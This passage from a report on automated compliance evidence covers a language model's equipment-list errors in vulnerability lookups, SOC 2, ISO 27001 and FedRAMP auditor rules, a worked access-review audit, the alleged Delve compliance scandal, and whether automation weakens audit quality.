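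Over five runs, the system found 90% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. None of the database entries it retrieved through fixed queries were invented. However, the language model's equipment list had an error rate of 12.5% when compared with a list that people had checked by hand. Those errors carried over into the lookups, and 8.5% of the results were false positives, such as a real vulnerability in a product the utility didn't have.

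The OSCAL files were still valid, because validation checks a file's structure, not whether the utility owns the equipment listed in it. Muth and Margraf recommend having a person check the equipment list before the lookups begin. The utility's staff usually know what they run, so they can correct a wrong product or version number quickly.

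## Whether auditors can rely on the result

Once a company has collected its evidence, an outside auditor has to decide whether to believe it. For SOC 2, that auditor is a licensed certified public accountant (CPA). Software can gather evidence for the CPA and run many of the tests, but the CPA has to form the opinion in the report.

### What the SOC 2 rules require

The AICPA classifies a SOC 2 audit as an examination, which is governed by its standard AT-C 205. The CPA must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the company's claims are free of material misstatement. This is the same level of assurance as in a financial statement audit, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*.

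The AICPA (2026) code of professional conduct also requires the CPA to be independent of the "responsible party", which in a SOC 2 audit is normally the company. A CPA who takes responsibility for designing or maintaining the company's controls puts that independence at risk, because they would then be judging their own work.

The rules for compliance vendors are less simple. If the vendor's services make it a responsible party too, the CPA must be independent of both, as the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains. Otherwise the CPA may do business with the vendor but has to assess whether the relationship threatens their judgment. The article warns about several kinds of arrangement:

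- the vendor supplies a large share of the CPA firm's clients;
- the vendor sets deadlines that ignore how much work the audit needs;
- the vendor sells the audit as part of a package and sets its price;
- the contract makes the CPA pay for access to evidence, or prevents the CPA from telling the client about problems.

If no safeguard can reduce a significant threat to an acceptable level, the CPA must decline or stop the audit. Some auditors would go further. Pierce (2022), in *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools*, argues that an audit firm affiliated with a vendor can't appear independent, since it would have a reason to keep quiet about faults in the vendor's product.

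AT-C 205 also requires the CPA to evaluate whether information from the client, including exports from a compliance product, is reliable enough to use. As part of this, the CPA must get evidence that the information is accurate and complete. In *IPE Fundamentals for SOC Examinations*, a presentation for the audit firm Forvis Mazars, Cardillo and Boggs (2026) say auditors can't rely on a report if the company can't explain how its systems generate it. When the information is unreliable, an auditor may have to conclude that a control failed even if staff carried it out properly.

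Pierce points out that a broken connection can leave old data on the dashboard and that anyone can edit a spreadsheet after exporting it. For higher-risk controls, he suggests that the auditor look in the original system.

State law allows only licensed CPAs to sign SOC reports. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki welcomes software that helps companies prepare and helps CPAs work faster, but she objects to CPAs signing ready-made reports without having done an audit.

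### Auditing the access reviews

Suppose the invented company gives its auditor two exports from its compliance product. One lists the 40 people who left last year and when IT disabled each account. The other contains the four quarterly access reviews.

The auditor first has to establish that 40 is the right number. Payroll records should show which employees left, but the person whose account stayed open for three weeks was a contractor, and contractors may not be on the payroll. The auditor could compare the list with contractors' invoices or contract end dates.

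Next, the auditor needs to know how the product built the list, including its date range and any filters. The auditor could watch someone run the export again to see whether the file had changed since the first export, and then compare some of the times in the list with the identity provider's log.

The quarterly reviews need a similar check, because the list that managers review may leave out the accounts in the company's second identity system. Cardillo and Boggs say auditors can't conclude that a control addressed the full risk when the list is incomplete, even if the reviewer did the job well.

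The auditor also has to test whether managers actually reviewed the access they approved. A product can record that a manager clicked "approve" on 300 accounts. If the manager did so within a minute in all four quarters and never removed anyone's access, the auditor should ask how the manager reviewed the accounts. If the manager asked for changes, the auditor can check whether IT made them.

If a contractor's account was closed three weeks late, software can check whether anyone logged in to it during that time and what data it could reach. The auditor then has to judge whether the company still met the relevant SOC 2 criterion. One late closure among 40 need not prevent a favorable opinion, but the report should list it among the test results so that customers can judge it for themselves.

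### ISO 27001 and FedRAMP 20x

For ISO 27001, the general rules for certification bodies are in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015). An auditor may use software to collect and analyze evidence, but the certification body decides whether to certify. The people who make that decision must not have carried out the audit, so in effect someone other than the auditor also has to be satisfied with the evidence.

The standard also bars a certification body from offering consulting on the systems it certifies and from marketing its audits as linked to a consultancy's services. If a consultancy claims that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular certification body, that body must act to correct the claim. A software vendor that writes its customers' policies could well count as a consultancy.

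FedRAMP goes furthest in asking for automated evidence. Under 20x, the approval route it launched in 2025, cloud providers show that they meet a set of security outcomes called Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP expects them to use automated checks where possible and to keep repeating the checks after approval.

An independent assessor still examines the provider's work. Under the rules for the 2025 pilots, assessors should evaluate the process that produces a result rather than accept a screenshot or other static output as proof. For a test of leavers' accounts, the assessor would look at how the program gets its list of leavers and what it does when a connection fails. FedRAMP then decides whether to authorize the service, and each government agency decides whether to use it.

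### The Delve case

The compliance startup Delve, which promised to use AI agents to collect evidence and write reports, raised $32 million in July 2025. In March 2026, an anonymous client writing as Deepdelver accused the company of selling fake compliance (*Delve*, 2026).

According to the post, Delve gave clients made-up evidence to adopt, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. It allegedly recorded training, background checks and device security as complete for some employees who had done nothing. Deepdelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without independent testing.

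The client's company had paid $6,000, down from an initial offer of $15,000, for a package that included SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. According to the post, the company got only a vulnerability scan.

Much of the evidence comes from a publicly accessible Delve spreadsheet that linked to clients' reports. Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and found the same sentence about endpoint security in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports allegedly contained identical test procedures and conclusions.

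Delve denies the accusations. After an anonymous email about the leak reached clients in December 2025, chief executive Karun Kaushik told them that the email's claims were "falsified" and that their audit reports were valid. He acknowledged that human error had made the document public and said it linked to draft reports. In a blog post on March 20, Delve argued that reports naturally overlap because clients of compliance platforms adopt a standard set of controls. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* newsletter, Delve called its templates "starting points only" and said clients had to review and finalize them.

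That is a reasonable explanation for identical controls, and perhaps for identical descriptions of them. It doesn't explain identical test results, which are for the auditor to write, not for the client to finalize. All 259 Type II reports stated, for example, that the company had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles during the audit period. Even if each company had a 99% chance of making no such change, the chance that all 259 made none would be only about 7%. At 90% each, the combined chance would be less than one in 500 billion. The reports also said that none of the 259 companies had lost a customer. In a section on cybersecurity insurance, every report gave a conclusion about security incidents instead.

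The strongest evidence that Delve wrote conclusions in advance is a group of drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its company or signed. But a draft can't show what an auditor did before signing the final version. That would take the signed reports and the auditors' working papers. Deepdelver is also an unhappy customer who admits to adopting policies that the company knew were inaccurate.

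In a notice on its website that doesn't name Delve, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. It says it will take action against members if it finds they broke professional standards or skipped peer review, in which other CPAs inspect a firm's work. It can also refer unlicensed firms to state regulators.

*The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, reports that the startup investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory around April 3 and asked the founders to leave its program. The post quotes a reportedly leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote about a breakdown of trust. By then Delve also faced an accusation that it had sold another startup's open-source software as its own, so the removal is weak evidence about whether the audit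 allegations are true. Neither the AICPA's notice nor Y Combinator's decision is a finding of fraud.

The case is also weak evidence about the reliability of AI, because Deepdelver describes the product as "practically devoid of any real AI". More than half the time, its chatbot's reply to the client was that the evidence was insufficient. Another AI feature filled in about 70% of a security questionnaire from a prospective customer. One of its answers was that the company had had a 200-hour penetration test. This was false, but it was written in the company's policies, so a model that read them perfectly would have given the same answer.

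If the allegations are true, a more accurate model would not have fixed the failures, because they were in the evidence and in the auditors' independence.

### Whether automation weakens audits

Many CPAs believe the market for quick SOC 2 reports has damaged audit quality. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says any five reports from some high-volume providers are identical apart from the client's logo. In the same article, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, worries that vendors promising speed and low prices push CPA firms to cut corners.

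These critics work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, and the article gives no figures on how common poor audits are. Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible CPA firms and that most of those firms use technology properly.

The argument about referrals is convincing even without figures. Every auditor has some reason to please the client who pays the fee. But a small firm that gets 200 clients from one vendor could lose all 200 fees if it reports failures that embarrass the vendor, and better software wouldn't remove that incentive to stay quiet.

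To make such problems easier to catch, the AICPA advised peer reviewers in May 2026 that one SOC 2 audit file is often not enough to judge a firm's work. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may compare several audits, often about five. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A firm that fails may have to revise its quality controls or have an outsider review its completed audits.

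Vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, but the best argument for automation is that it can test every record. An auditor who checks a random 10 of the invented company's 40 leavers has a 25% chance of picking the contractor whose account was closed late, and a 63% chance with a sample of 25. An automated test of all 40 will find the late closure if the data is right. It can also flag the open account in March instead of at the end of the year.

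But neither method can find the contractor's account if HR left it off the list. Checking that the list is complete matters more when every record is tested, because "100% tested" sounds reassuring.

Sampling is still useful for checking the tool itself. The auditor could let the software test all 40 leavers, then trace ten of them back to the original logs and contracts. The AICPA's guidance on financial audits allows this combination. Thomson Reuters' *AICPA issues technical QAs on technology use in financial statement audits* reports that, under the guidance, software can analyze a complete population but may not eliminate the need for sampling.

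Used this way, automation should improve an audit, because the auditor spends less time collecting screenshots and can spend more on questions such as whether managers really read the access lists. But a firm under pressure to lower its price may instead cut the saved hours from the audit. Linton and his colleagues recommend that a company choosing an auditor ask about the firm's capacity, its peer review results, how it picks samples and how it stays independent of the vendor that recommended it.
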